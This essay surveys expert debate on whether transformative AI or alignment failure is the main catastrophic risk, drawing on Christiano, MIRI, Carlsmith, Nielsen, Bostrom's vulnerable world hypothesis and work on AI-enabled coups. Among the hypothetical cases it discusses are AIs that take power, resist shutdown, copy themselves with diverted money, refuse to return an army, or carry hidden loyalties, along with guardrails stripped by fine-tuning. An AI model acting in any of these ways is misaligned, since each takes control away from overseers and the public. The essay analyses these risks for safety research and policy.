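# Is transformative AI itself the catastrophic risk, or is it alignment failure? What the answer implies for later dangers

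## What is claimed, and what the words mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, mainly by automating research and most other work. Many researchers worry that its arrival could lead to human extinction or another loss from which humanity never recovers. They disagree about what would cause such a catastrophe.

On one account, the catastrophe happens because people build AI systems that don't try to do what anyone wants, and those systems end up in charge because they are more capable than people. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, is more concerned about the power that superintelligent AI will confer than about any rogue system. Researchers may learn how to get an AI to try to do what people want. That would end the danger if disobedient AI is its only source, but if the danger comes from the power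 AI confers, it would remain and might even arrive sooner.

A more qualified position grants something to both accounts. It has three steps:

1. Transformative AI need not be catastrophic in itself. If the systems try to do what people want, their arrival could go well.
2. Solving that problem removes one danger and leaves later ones. Sooner or later, research will produce another technology that causes a catastrophe unless people prevent its use.
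3. Nobody knows how much time the world would have before then, especially if the measure is how much thinking gets done and not how many years go by. Politics may change in that time, for better or worse.

Paul Christiano, who later ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, put forward a version of this in November 2016. Christiano (2016), in *Handling destructive technology*, granted that solving the problem only amounts to "delaying the inevitable" where the need for global coordination is concerned, and thought the work high-impact anyway. (At that time he wrote "AI control" where he now writes "alignment".)

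Someone could accept part of this and reject the rest. They might agree that obedient AI would be safe but deny that anything worse is coming, because such AI would help governments deal with whatever came next. Or they might expect the next danger within months, which would make the extra time of little value.

The idea that disobedient AI is one danger among several is now common. *Alignment is not all you need* sorts the usual worries into malfunctions, misuse and loss of control. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists five risks to civilization, including AI with unpredictable or misaligned goals and misuse by small groups. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, quotes Amodei's warning that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". Unlike these lists, Christiano's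 argument puts the dangers in the order they would arrive, which raises the question of how long the gap between one and the next would be.

### The terms

An AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. Christiano gives essentially this definition in Filan (2021), an interview for the podcast AXRP. An aligned AI can still make mistakes, just as a house-sitter who misreads the owner's note and overwaters the plants is still trying to do what the owner wants. A house-sitter who understands the note and throws a party anyway is not aligned with the owner. An AI can also be aligned with operators whose aims are bad, as a getaway driver may be with bank robbers.

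Alignment failure means that an AI pursues aims its operators did not intend. In the worst case, such AIs take power from humanity. Christiano compares them to bad employees, but asks his interviewer to imagine ten of them for every human. They would do nearly all the world's thinking and, if nobody is careful, run most of the important militaries. His default image is of a person who is very rich on paper and keeps giving instructions that never have any effect, while nobody can find out who is responsible. War is not the main outcome he pictures.

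An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster from which humanity fully recovers does not count. Christiano draws no sharp line between existential and lesser catastrophes, and prefers to ask what fraction of humanity's potential an event would destroy.

A destructive technology is one that would cause a catastrophe unless people coordinate to prevent its use. Matches at a campsite in a very dry forest are an example, because one careless camper is enough to start a fire even if most are careful. Coordination here means an arrangement strong enough to stop everyone, such as a fire ban with a ranger who can enforce it, and not just a notice asking people to be sensible. Christiano calls achieving this "getting our house in order." The interval is the time between the first aligned transformative AI and the next destructive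 technology. At the campsite, it is the time the campers have to hire the ranger before someone arrives with matches.

A state risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts, such as the risk to a family living below a volcano. A transition risk comes from making a change and ends when the change is complete, such as the risk of crossing a rope bridge. On the three-step view, building the first transformative AI carries a transition risk, and living without strong coordination in a world that keeps inventing things carries a state risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of a catastrophe over time. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through fifty years without one is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent.

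Lock-in happens when a political order or a set of values becomes so stable that later generations cannot change it. Christiano has a similar worry. He thinks AI will change how people argue and what they come to want, and if a society took a bad turn in the process, its members would be content with the result. No one unaffected would be left to call for another try. This is also a transition risk, and perfectly obedient AI doesn't obviously remove it.

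### Two meanings of "aligned"

In August 2019 AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, interviewed Christiano about why he was more hopeful than many of his colleagues. As part of his answer, in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he defined alignment as the AI trying to do what we want, and said he had started saying "intent alignment" where "alignment" might be confusing. By his account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group much more pessimistic about alignment, used "aligned AI" to mean "an AI that produces good outcomes when you run it", a definition he objected to "a lot".

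Suppose an extremist asks an AI to help him make a nerve agent, the AI tries its best to help, and people die as a result. The AI is aligned with the extremist in Christiano's sense, but the deaths mean it isn't aligned in the sense Christiano attributes to MIRI.

The meaning of "AI could still cause a catastrophe after we solve alignment" depends on how alignment is defined. If alignment is about what the AI is trying to do, the sentence is a claim about the world that evidence can support or undermine. If alignment means good outcomes, the sentence contradicts itself, because any catastrophe caused by AI would show that some AI was not aligned. Two people who define alignment differently could therefore agree on every fact about the nerve agent and still disagree about whether solving alignment is enough.

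In the interview, for example, Christiano was asked whether he and MIRI would agree on which AIs were aligned if they could see everything the AIs would do. He first said they probably would, then recalled the other definition and said they probably wouldn't if MIRI was using it.

So part of the dispute is verbal. The broad definition leaves the danger of the nerve agent in place but counts the extremist, and everyone like him, as part of the alignment problem. That makes alignment a far larger job than getting a machine to do as it is told. The narrow definition keeps the two problems separate, so it is better for anyone who wants to know what remains once the technical problem is solved. Its drawback is that "aligned" sounds like praise. Cotra argues in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"* that a perfectly aligned AI won't want to deliberately disregard what its designers intended,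 but that this isn't enough to make AI good for the world.

People still disagree about what "alignment" means. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* argues that the term once meant building minds that could become vastly superhuman with things still going well, and that AI companies have weakened it to mean systems that do approximately what people ask. Under the essay's test, an obedient AI is not aligned in the original sense if someone can use it to write code that strips the safeguards from other AIs and sets them to dangerous research. One reader replied that the AI's own guardrails needn't prevent this, since surveillance like that used by states for nuclear weapons might do so instead. That reply is mainly about whether to build the protection into the AI or into institutions, and agreeing on a definition would not settle that question.

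Another reader pointed out that "does what you ask" doesn't describe Anthropic's model Claude very well, because Claude is trained to refuse or redirect some requests. The narrow definition can cover this behavior, but only if it specifies whose wishes count, since a model that turns the extremist away may be doing exactly what its maker wants.

### What "solved" covers

Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, counts the problem as solved when people have built superintelligent agents, can safely get the main benefits out of them, and have avoided a loss of control, which he defines as rogue AIs becoming the dominant actors on the planet. He deliberately doesn't require that the safety last, even for the first few decades. One developer might solve the problem while someone else's rogue AI is already loose. That developer might also hold too small a share of the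 world's power to protect anyone, or its methods might be too slow or costly to keep up with reckless competitors.

An alignment method that works in one laboratory removes the danger there. Solving alignment "removes one danger" for the whole world only if everyone who can build such systems uses the method or stops building them, and that already takes some of the coordination that the later dangers are supposed to require.

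Carlsmith also describes two cases in which a dictator puts an AI general in command of his army. They fill the right-hand column of this table, which separates what the AI is trying to do from what its operator wants it for.

| | Operator's purpose is harmless | Operator's purpose is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | An AI books the train its user asked for | An AI general invades a neighbouring country because the dictator ordered it to |
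| Misaligned AI | An AI that keeps a firm's accounts diverts money to run copies of itself | An AI general ignores the dictator's orders and won't give the army back |

Solving alignment deals with the embezzling bookkeeper and the mutinous general. It does nothing about the obedient general, and may make it more dependable. Carlsmith even allows that a rogue AI might sometimes act better by human moral standards than the dictator it disobeyed, if its values happened to be better than his. Nobody should plan on that, but it shows how much "aligned" and "good" can differ.

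### What would count as success

Christiano told AI Impacts that he and MIRI also disagree about what would count as a win. An aligned AI might, for example, build a second AI whose goal is to destroy everything. Christiano's answer to this case was "that's the AI's fault. That's not my job," while MIRI, as he describes it, tends to count preventing it as part of its task.

He gave two reasons. One is that the first AI will be much smarter than the people who made it and will know much more about the situation it faces, so work humans do in advance is less likely to decide the outcome. The other is that he wants a clean problem that people could hope to finish. He said that if an AI makes mistakes while building a nuclear reactor, part of the problem belongs to people who think about AI and part to people who think about nuclear waste.

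His own aim is to leave "future people", by which he said he meant mostly AIs, in a position "roughly as good as our situation". They might cope by aligning their successors or by agreeing not to build anything crazier. The second option would be coordination in the full sense.

This is a modest standard, because we are about to build something that could ruin us, and no agreement in force could stop everyone from trying. Successors in a position about as good as ours could still destroy themselves, and Christiano's project would have succeeded on its own terms. Later dangers are therefore no objection to his view, because his goal allows for them. They are, however, a reason not to conclude from "we solved alignment" that the future is safe. According to Christiano, MIRI's idea of a win includes having dealt with the "whole list of future challenges", so the same course of events could be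 a success by his standard and a failure by MIRI's.

Christiano disagrees with MIRI, whose view he was describing, and MIRI's public position has since moved to a more basic point. MIRI's *The Problem* holds that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt development. If so, without a halt, humanity won't survive to face the later dangers, and coordination has to come before the AI is built.

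Carlsmith agrees with Christiano about the scope of the task: "It is not for us to solve the whole future". He wants to put future people, who may just be ourselves in a few years, in a position to get safe superintelligent help with their own problems. Both rely on the AI being good at solving the problems that come next. That's reasonable for technical problems but less clearly so for political ones, where the difficulty often lies in what the parties want, and an aligned AI will by definition help its own side.

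### Two ways of measuring time

Calendar time is what clocks measure, while subjective time measures how much thinking, research or negotiation gets done. For most of history the distinction hardly mattered, because all three happened at roughly human speed.

Suppose that AI systems do ten years' worth of research each year, while elections, pregnancies and human ageing keep their usual pace. During a government's four-year term, science would then advance as much as it used to in forty years.

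Christiano expects something like this. He told Filan that there may be little calendar time before "crazy stuff is happening every month", but that a great deal of cognitive work would happen along the way. If a nuclear war then broke out, people watching from outside would say that their crazy AI had started it, while the AIs would see it as one of many coordination problems they had faced after generations of change. He compared this to blaming nuclear war on the industrial revolution, which he thought reasonable as long as one accepts that a great many risks then count as AI risks. Whether transformative AI "is" the catastrophe therefore depends partly on how far down the chain of causes one still attributes harm to it.

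The length of the interval also depends on which measure is used. If it lasts one calendar year at the tenfold speed, voters have one year, while researchers working on defences have the equivalent of ten if they are AIs. Diplomats have something in between, because AI negotiators could work through a decade's worth of drafts, but ministers would still have to read the result and parliaments vote on it.

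Destructive technologies come out of research, so they arrive sooner when research speeds up. Natural risks are different, since a family living under a volcano faces the same risk each year however fast research goes. If each year's worth of research carries a fixed chance of producing something ruinous, then research at ten times the speed puts a decade's worth of that risk into a single year, quite possibly one without an election.

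## Would transformative AI that does what it is told still be catastrophic?

Faster research brings a catastrophe closer only if there is something catastrophic to discover. Those who mainly fear disobedient AI and those who mainly fear the power AI confers both argue from examples and analogies, and mainly about physical destruction: plagues, bombs and weapons nobody has thought of yet. (Obedient AI could also help someone seize a country, or slowly leave most people without influence, but neither requires a new weapon.)

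### Why put alignment first?

In a 2023 post on his blog Cold Takes, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, listed ways transformative AI could go badly wrong. He put misaligned AI first and pointed out that if AI systems defeat humanity, the other dangers stop mattering. Those include one country getting far ahead of the rest, bad early laws about digital minds, and change too fast for society to absorb.

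He also thought misaligned AI was likely unless people took specific steps to prevent it, that those steps were far from straightforward, and that the odds would improve as more people understood the problem. The goal was clear to him because an AI victory over humanity would be bad, whereas he doubted that anyone could yet say which digital minds should have rights and expect the answer to hold up.

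Some of these are reasons to work on alignment, and don't show that the other dangers are small. Karnofsky himself briefly raises the possibility that powerful AI spreads too widely before anyone has assessed the risks. He guesses that if people avoid the worst, and otherwise get the future they would have had anyway but sooner, life will probably be better than it is now, though he is very far from confident.

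MIRI makes a more ambitious case. An AI that can finish long, difficult projects has to keep pursuing its goal when things get in the way, much as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. Developers train a modern AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals into it, so the goals it ends up with may only resemble the ones they intended. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they ended up liking junk food. Having more resources and not being switched off helps with nearly any goal. People need the same resources and might try to switch the AI off, so a superintelligent AI with the wrong goal would have reason to get rid of them even if it didn't hate them.

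To explain why it would win, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as we do, and so get through about two hundred years of thinking every week. They would still have to wait for their experiments, but MIRI expects them to plan so carefully that they need few. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments step in soon and aggressively.

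On this view it doesn't matter who builds the AI, because a democracy and a dictatorship would both lose control of it. MIRI also doesn't worry much about people asking a superintelligent AI to do terrible things, since nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI any particular goal, whether that is ending the world or curing cancer.

But suppose someone did find out how to make a superintelligence obedient. MIRI's fast scientists win because they invent things people can't defend themselves against. If such inventions are possible, an obedient superintelligence could make them too, and safety would depend on nobody asking for them. So half of the argument for fearing disobedient AI also applies to obedient AI. The argument is incomplete, though, because a weapon that only a superintelligence with its own factories can build is much less worrying than one a student could build at home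 with an AI's instructions.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, and that this is much more likely than humanity killing itself "with destructive physical technologies". He gave no argument for the comparison, but one of his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, suggests a reason. Christiano expects AI to improve gradually, so that before any system could overpower people with molecular machines, earlier systems would either have killed them "in more boring ways" or have pushed human research far ahead.

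"Much more likely" ranks the risks but doesn't measure how much danger would remain if alignment were solved, so Christiano could be right about the ranking even if aligned AI isn't safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 100 possible futures, 20 end in an AI takeover and 2 in a war or plague that people start with new weapons. Solving alignment would then remove ten times as much danger as preventing the weapons. But those 2 futures would still end in catastrophe, and perhaps one or two of the other 20 would as well, because the people in them would now live long enough to face the weapons.

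### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen begins with a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligent AI to design a pandemic virus and help him release it. Such people exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders predicted the apocalypse and then tried to start it. According to a historian Nielsen quotes, police raids found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's actual attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that AI will make people like this much more competent.

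The obvious answer is that an aligned AI would refuse. Nielsen has several reasons for not relying on that.

Nielsen starts from the nature of knowledge. Quantum mechanics, which physicists worked out in the early twentieth century, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. He doesn't think anyone could have had the benefits without the bomb. In a later talk, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) says he expects the same of biology, because a researcher who learns how to lower a therapy's rate of lethal side effects has often also learnt how to raise it. He calls this a heuristic, and says that whether deep understanding leads to more good than harm is an empirical question about the universe we happen to live in.

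People can also remove an AI's guardrails, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who in 2023 retrained an openly released language model for a few hundred dollars and found it far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. He also gives the newer example of Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its developers left every virus that infects animals, plants or other complex life out of the training data, and the model was very bad at producing viruses that infect humans. But they released the model and its training code, and warned that further training might undo the precaution. Companies have a legitimate reason to do that training, because gene therapies rely on modified viruses that can get into human cells.

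The evidence here is good, but it covers only models that anyone can download. An outsider doesn't have the same freedom with a model that stays on its maker's servers. Giving a would-be attacker far more help is also still some way short of producing a virus.

Nielsen's argument therefore also depends on AI without guardrails spreading, and he expects it to. Armed forces won't want a model whose guardrails block information about weapons, and some open-source developers object to guardrails on principle. Everyone who wants an AI to understand the world is trying to model the same reality, but guardrails depend on what a society agrees to forbid, and societies disagree. Even if the best-known systems all refuse to help the cultist, he can look for one without guardrails.

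Finally, Nielsen thinks that alignment work itself makes things worse. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique Christiano helped develop, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people rate highly. Earlier chatbots were often offensive. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and its success helped start a race toward superintelligence. Nielsen concludes that alignment makes each generation of AI easier to sell and so brings the next one sooner. He believes, though he desperately hopes he is wrong, that many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something about as bad, more likely.

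This is a serious charge, and the evidence for it is thin. RLHF is only one case, and nobody knows how long it would have taken to build a polite chatbot without it. How much the charge matters also depends on how likely one thinks a takeover is. Someone who expects unaligned AI to kill everyone might gladly lose a few years in exchange for a method that prevented it.

Nielsen isn't against aligning superintelligent AI. In a June 2025 postscript, he compares alignment to the arm strength of a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. She needs strong arms, but she will get slower if she only lifts weights. He expects companies to pay for alignment anyway because their customers want it, so someone choosing what to work on should pick the things no company will pay for, such as better institutions and defences.

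Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at the Astera Institute, raised the possibility that a single AI ends up dominating the world. The cultist would then have no other system to try, and the outcome would depend on whether that AI was aligned. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and that companies would still fund it. He suspects that alignment work has made a single dominant AI less likely but has also brought it closer in time. Even if he is right on both points, the argument from spread fails if there is only one system, and the danger would then come from whoever controlled it.

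### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nielsen's argument rests on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and people can't uninvent a technology once it exists.

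An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. The physicist Leo Szilard didn't know that when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make a bomb. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. Explaining to them why they must not publish would have spread the secret. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all the world's glass. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with informers, police raids on private homes and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials.

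The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the world will at some point have capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly the world as it is, and it has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are illegal and that almost everyone condemns.
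- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states think their vital security is involved.
- People and states have many different motives. Most are largely out for themselves, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is much lower than the one for existential catastrophe.

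He distinguishes four ways in which it could happen.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few who want it can cause it | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors stand to gain from a devastating act | A nuclear stand-off in which only the side that strikes first survives |
| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | A climate several times as sensitive to carbon dioxide as ours |
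| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead with it | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter |

Nielsen's cultist is a case of Type 1. An obedient AI that designs a first strike for a government belongs under Type 2a, and its obedience doesn't make it any safer. Misaligned AI has a place in the table too. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a race in which the leading developer must either launch a superintelligent AI before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless, and he counts this as Type 2a. Alignment failure would then be one black ball among others, which is also how Nielsen sees it. But Nielsen is looking for "recipes for ruin" that are cheap and easy to follow, while Bostrom's black balls can be expensive. Nielsen admits that the first superintelligent AI will probably cost an enormous amount, so it would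 be a recipe for ruin only once the price had fallen.

Bostrom's treatment of Type 1 also helps to show how much good it would do if most AI systems refused to help attackers. Suppose one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or about 8,000 people worldwide. Bostrom thinks halving that number would more plausibly cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent than by half, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate the world with a new technology.

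If the number of attackers needed could be anywhere from 1 to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, the chance that 8,000 are enough is the base-10 logarithm of 8,000 divided by 5, or 78 per cent. Halving the number of attackers to 4,000 lowers the chance only to 72 per cent. Bostrom was thinking of changing people's motives, but the calculation is the same if AI systems refuse to help half of the attackers. The systems would have to stop all but about 300 of the 8,000 to bring the chance down to 50 per cent, and all but three to bring it down to 10 per cent. Under these assumptions, guardrails that work most of the time reduce the risk surprisingly little.

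According to Bostrom, much stronger policing and global governance would work. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they come in, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom doesn't recommend building it. He says such powers could protect despots from rebellion, and a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

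The tags would be useless if the AI watching the recordings had aims of its own. This surveillance, one of the few general protections against black balls, therefore depends on solving alignment first. It would also give whoever ran it the means to control everyone else.

### Could aligned AI deal with the next danger?

An aligned AI might decline to invent such things, because its developers could train it never to develop a technology that human institutions can't keep up with. This rule would be better than a guardrail against bad customers, since AI would be doing most of the inventing and the rule would apply whoever was asking. But every system capable of the research would have to follow it, and a government seeking a military advantage would have a motive to leave it out. The rule also goes beyond alignment in the narrow sense, since the AI would sometimes have to disobey its operator.

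Perhaps AI could at least foresee the danger, as people sometimes have. Szilard thought of a chain reaction about five years before chemists discovered nuclear fission, and biologists have warned about mirror bacteria that nobody has yet made. A much more intelligent system ought to do better.

Nielsen's reason for doubt is Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute to the explosion. Radioactive fallout poisoned people on nearby islands. Nielsen is glad that the mistake wasn't in a calculation from eight years earlier, when physicists had correctly concluded that a thermonuclear explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere.

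A superintelligence would presumably have noticed the lithium. But Szilard foresaw the bomb, and the United States built it partly because he had warned President Roosevelt about it. When rivals fear each other, a warning about a weapon can encourage them to build it.

The remaining reply is defence, which Nielsen considers the best. Governments could control the equipment for making viruses and screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, with help from superintelligent AI. Very few people want to end the world, so defenders would have most of the AI. People also have a good record of dealing with new dangers as they appear. For each failure like asbestos, they have fixed the early problems of thousands of other inventions.

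His answer is that AI could find new threats as fast as it can do research, but protecting people from them often takes a response from the whole of society, which happens at the pace of institutions. In *Which Future?* he compares this with fire. People made towns safer with building codes, better materials and alarms, not by inventing a match that won't burn them down. In 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion to it. Nielsen calls this kind of work "external alignment". It costs more than aligning an AI, takes longer and earns companies less.

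The comparison can also support the optimists, since anyone can buy matches, including arsonists, and towns have survived. But people had thousands of years to develop defences against fire, and no single match could burn down every town at once. If AI produces a dozen new and equally accessible means of destruction in a decade, the record with fire will be a limited guide.

In his new talk, Nielsen argues that companies provide plenty of safety when customers can see the harm and the company suffers for it too. Deaths per airline passenger, for example, have fallen by a factor of about fifty in fifty years. Companies do much worse when the harm shows up decades later, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with polluted air. Nielsen expects the worst harms from AI to be of this second kind. A company will take credit for a drug its model designed, but he doubts that it will accept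 responsibility for a weapon that somebody designs with a different model built on the same know-how.

The talk also makes Nielsen's position easier to defend. In 2025 he asked whether a recipe for ruin exists. Now he asks how vulnerable the world is, and treats the answer as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause mayhem but not extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, but only by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he thinks, bioengineering lets smaller groups cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost. He no longer has to claim that one cheap invention could kill everyone, and he can say that better institutions make the world less vulnerable even if they never make it safe.

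It follows that no generation can solve the problem permanently. Nielsen says that even AIs that had replaced humanity would have to worry about their own successors. Christiano would settle for leaving them about as well placed as we are, but Nielsen doesn't think our position is good enough, and he admits he has no overall plan for improving it.

Even if Bostrom is wrong about the urn and there is no easy way to cause a catastrophe, misaligned AI could still be catastrophic. If AI systems ran the power stations, the water supply and large numbers of ordinary robots, they could together cut people off from what they need to live, without any new weapon. Christiano thinks the gap between AI that only does research and AI that controls everything may be less than a year. So a sceptic about black balls still has reason to work on alignment. An AI takeover can fairly be classified as a special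 case of the vulnerable world, but that doesn't mean the general remedies would prevent it. Tracking laboratory equipment, for example, would not stop a misaligned AI from shutting down a power station it controlled.

### Safety as a permanent job

Stephen Casper argues that if humanity survives the arrival of transformative AI, either one coalition will control the technology or it will spread. He thinks spread is much more likely, citing the fact that nuclear weapons could have allowed one country to dominate the world in the 1940s, but none did. Once AI has spread, some of its developers will almost inevitably be reckless or malicious. Alignment would be enough for safety only if everyone in control of AI were reliably responsible and no catastrophe came from complicated effects across society.

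Casper points out that people have practically solved "nuclear alignment", since nuclear technology reliably produces electricity or destroys cities, whichever its users want. The remaining danger of nuclear war is institutional. He therefore wants the field to focus on strengthening governments' ability to oversee AI, on transparency and accountability, and on preparing for disasters. He expects this work to be "neverending" and "unsexy".

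The comparison with nuclear warheads is a strong answer to anyone who thinks obedience guarantees safety. But it leaves out the reason people worry about alignment, which is that AI, unlike a warhead, might have plans of its own. If warheads could choose their own targets, controlling them would have been a more urgent problem than diplomacy.

Byrnes made a similar point in reply to Casper. He said that hardly any prominent alignment researcher believes alignment is sufficient. He argued that it is still necessary, because without it more and more people will be able to build powerful systems that don't care whether humans live. He compared this to laboratories that sometimes study dangerous viruses without the best available precautions. Someone should press them to do better, but inventing the precautions was not a waste of time.

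The real disagreement is over whether alignment methods are already good enough. Casper thinks it more likely than not that they are, which would make institutions the obvious thing to work on next. But if he's wrong, those institutions will be trying to regulate AI that nobody can control.

Another reader thought Casper's task would eventually end, arguing that people could solve most coordination problems by being smarter. This reader expected a few dangerous decades, after which far more capable minds would deal with the problems we can't solve now.

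The Cold War suggests that intelligence alone is not enough to make rivals cooperate. According to Bostrom, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and getting rid of most of their weapons could have saved over ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. The negotiators were intelligent, but the two sides didn't trust each other and no one could enforce an agreement. AI might help with trust if it made inspections more reliable. In 2019, Christiano gave humanity even odds of rising to a new challenge of this size, and he lowered them after watching the response to Covid.

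### The premises that divide them

Much of the disagreement depends on how many groups will have powerful AI that does whatever they ask. Suppose each group has one chance in a thousand per year of using it to cause a catastrophe, independently of the others. The yearly risk is then about 1 per cent with ten groups and 63 per cent with a thousand. Someone who expects ten can reasonably regard alignment as most of the problem, at least for a few decades. Nielsen and Casper expect closer to a thousand. Keeping the number down would take strong coordination or a dominant power, and a dominant power brings its own dangers.

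They also disagree about whether defence can keep up with attack. AI should speed up defensive research, such as vaccine design, but it will do less to speed up fitting air filters in every school or getting forty governments to sign an agreement. Attackers have to do physical work as well, though. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, once said he knew a way of making a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. After his remarks appeared in print, at least two people outside the weapons programmes came up with plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, probably because governments still control the uranium and plutonium. Whether a similar defence would work against a virus depends on whether making one requires an ingredient as scarce as plutonium.

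Both questions depend on the one about the urn, for which there is the least evidence. Nielsen thinks the world is likely to be vulnerable in this way, but he describes a long email exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects who thinks it extremely unlikely. Neither could prove anything to the other, and each relied on instincts from his own field. Nielsen expects that one of them will be shocked when superintelligence arrives, and he hopes that he is the one who is wrong.

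## How power and politics could change once AI is aligned

Obedient AI could do lasting political damage even if no later technology is what Bostrom calls a black ball, one that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A few people could use obedient AI to take over a country, or most of humanity could slowly lose influence over governments and companies. Governments might also use it to coordinate in the ways that later technologies will require. Christiano's case for alignment depends partly on which of these happens, because the extra time alignment provides is most valuable if it leaves the world better able to handle the next danger.

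### Seizing power

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to occupy the broadcasting station, officials have to keep the ministries running, and any of them can refuse or warn the government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plotter has to confide in 200 people and each has a 3 per cent chance of informing on him. The chance that nobody informs is 0.97 to the power of 200, or about 0.2 per cent. If he needs only five people, the chance rises to 86 per cent.

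Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in established democracies. AI would first have to become good enough to do the work of soldiers and officials. Governments would then have to give it that work, including control of weapons. A small group would also have to control these systems, take over the country and stay in power.

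A head of state could get this kind of control openly, by replacing staff with AI that is loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company could do it secretly, with military robots that pass the army's security tests and carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. Or a few executives or officials could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design, and use it to build up their power until nobody can stop them.

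Alignment makes coups and repression easier. A plotter whose robots might pursue their own goals is in a worse position than one with unreliable officers, and may decide not to try. Carlsmith's obedient AI general would remove that worry. It would also remove two limits that human armies place on governments. A government can't treat the population too badly if its soldiers come from that population, and individual soldiers can refuse an order to shoot.

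AI soldiers also differ from human ones in that copies of the same model will probably all make the same decision about whether to join a coup, while human soldiers each decide for themselves. If the developer has trained the model well to refuse, the AI army may be more loyal to the constitution than any human army has been, but if the model has a hidden loyalty, every copy will share it.

A coup of this kind is most likely to fail at the handover of weapons. When the handover begins, people still run the armies, courts and rival companies, and most of them would lose from a coup. They would have to let one person's machines take over enough force to defeat everyone else. This could be hard to prevent because no single step has to look like a coup. An air force might automate its drones one year and its maintenance the next, and hurry because a rival country is doing the same. Secret loyalties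 in the AI systems would be especially dangerous, because the people approving each step would believe that the systems obeyed the law.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to set and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several groups so that no group has a large advantage. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, watch the leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an army bought a third of its robots from each of three firms, a plotter inside one firm would control only a third of them and would still have to deal with the rest.

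Sharing the best systems conflicts with keeping them away from people like Nielsen's cultist. Developers can do both if they share access with a few bodies that can check one another, such as a legislature, the courts and a rival agency, rather than releasing the systems to everyone. Giving ten such groups access could make a coup much harder without creating the risk that comes with giving it to a thousand.

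A model that refuses to help with a coup might have to disobey the president, who may be its operator. So even once developers know how to make military AI obedient, someone still has to decide whom it should obey.

A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power. The plotters would have to trust their AI with the takeover, and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control at the same time. If the AI then handed power back to them, that would at least be evidence that alignment was working, so a lasting human dictatorship of this kind would be partly a product of successful alignment. Such a dictatorship would need no further invention once AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, so it could come at the beginning of the interval.

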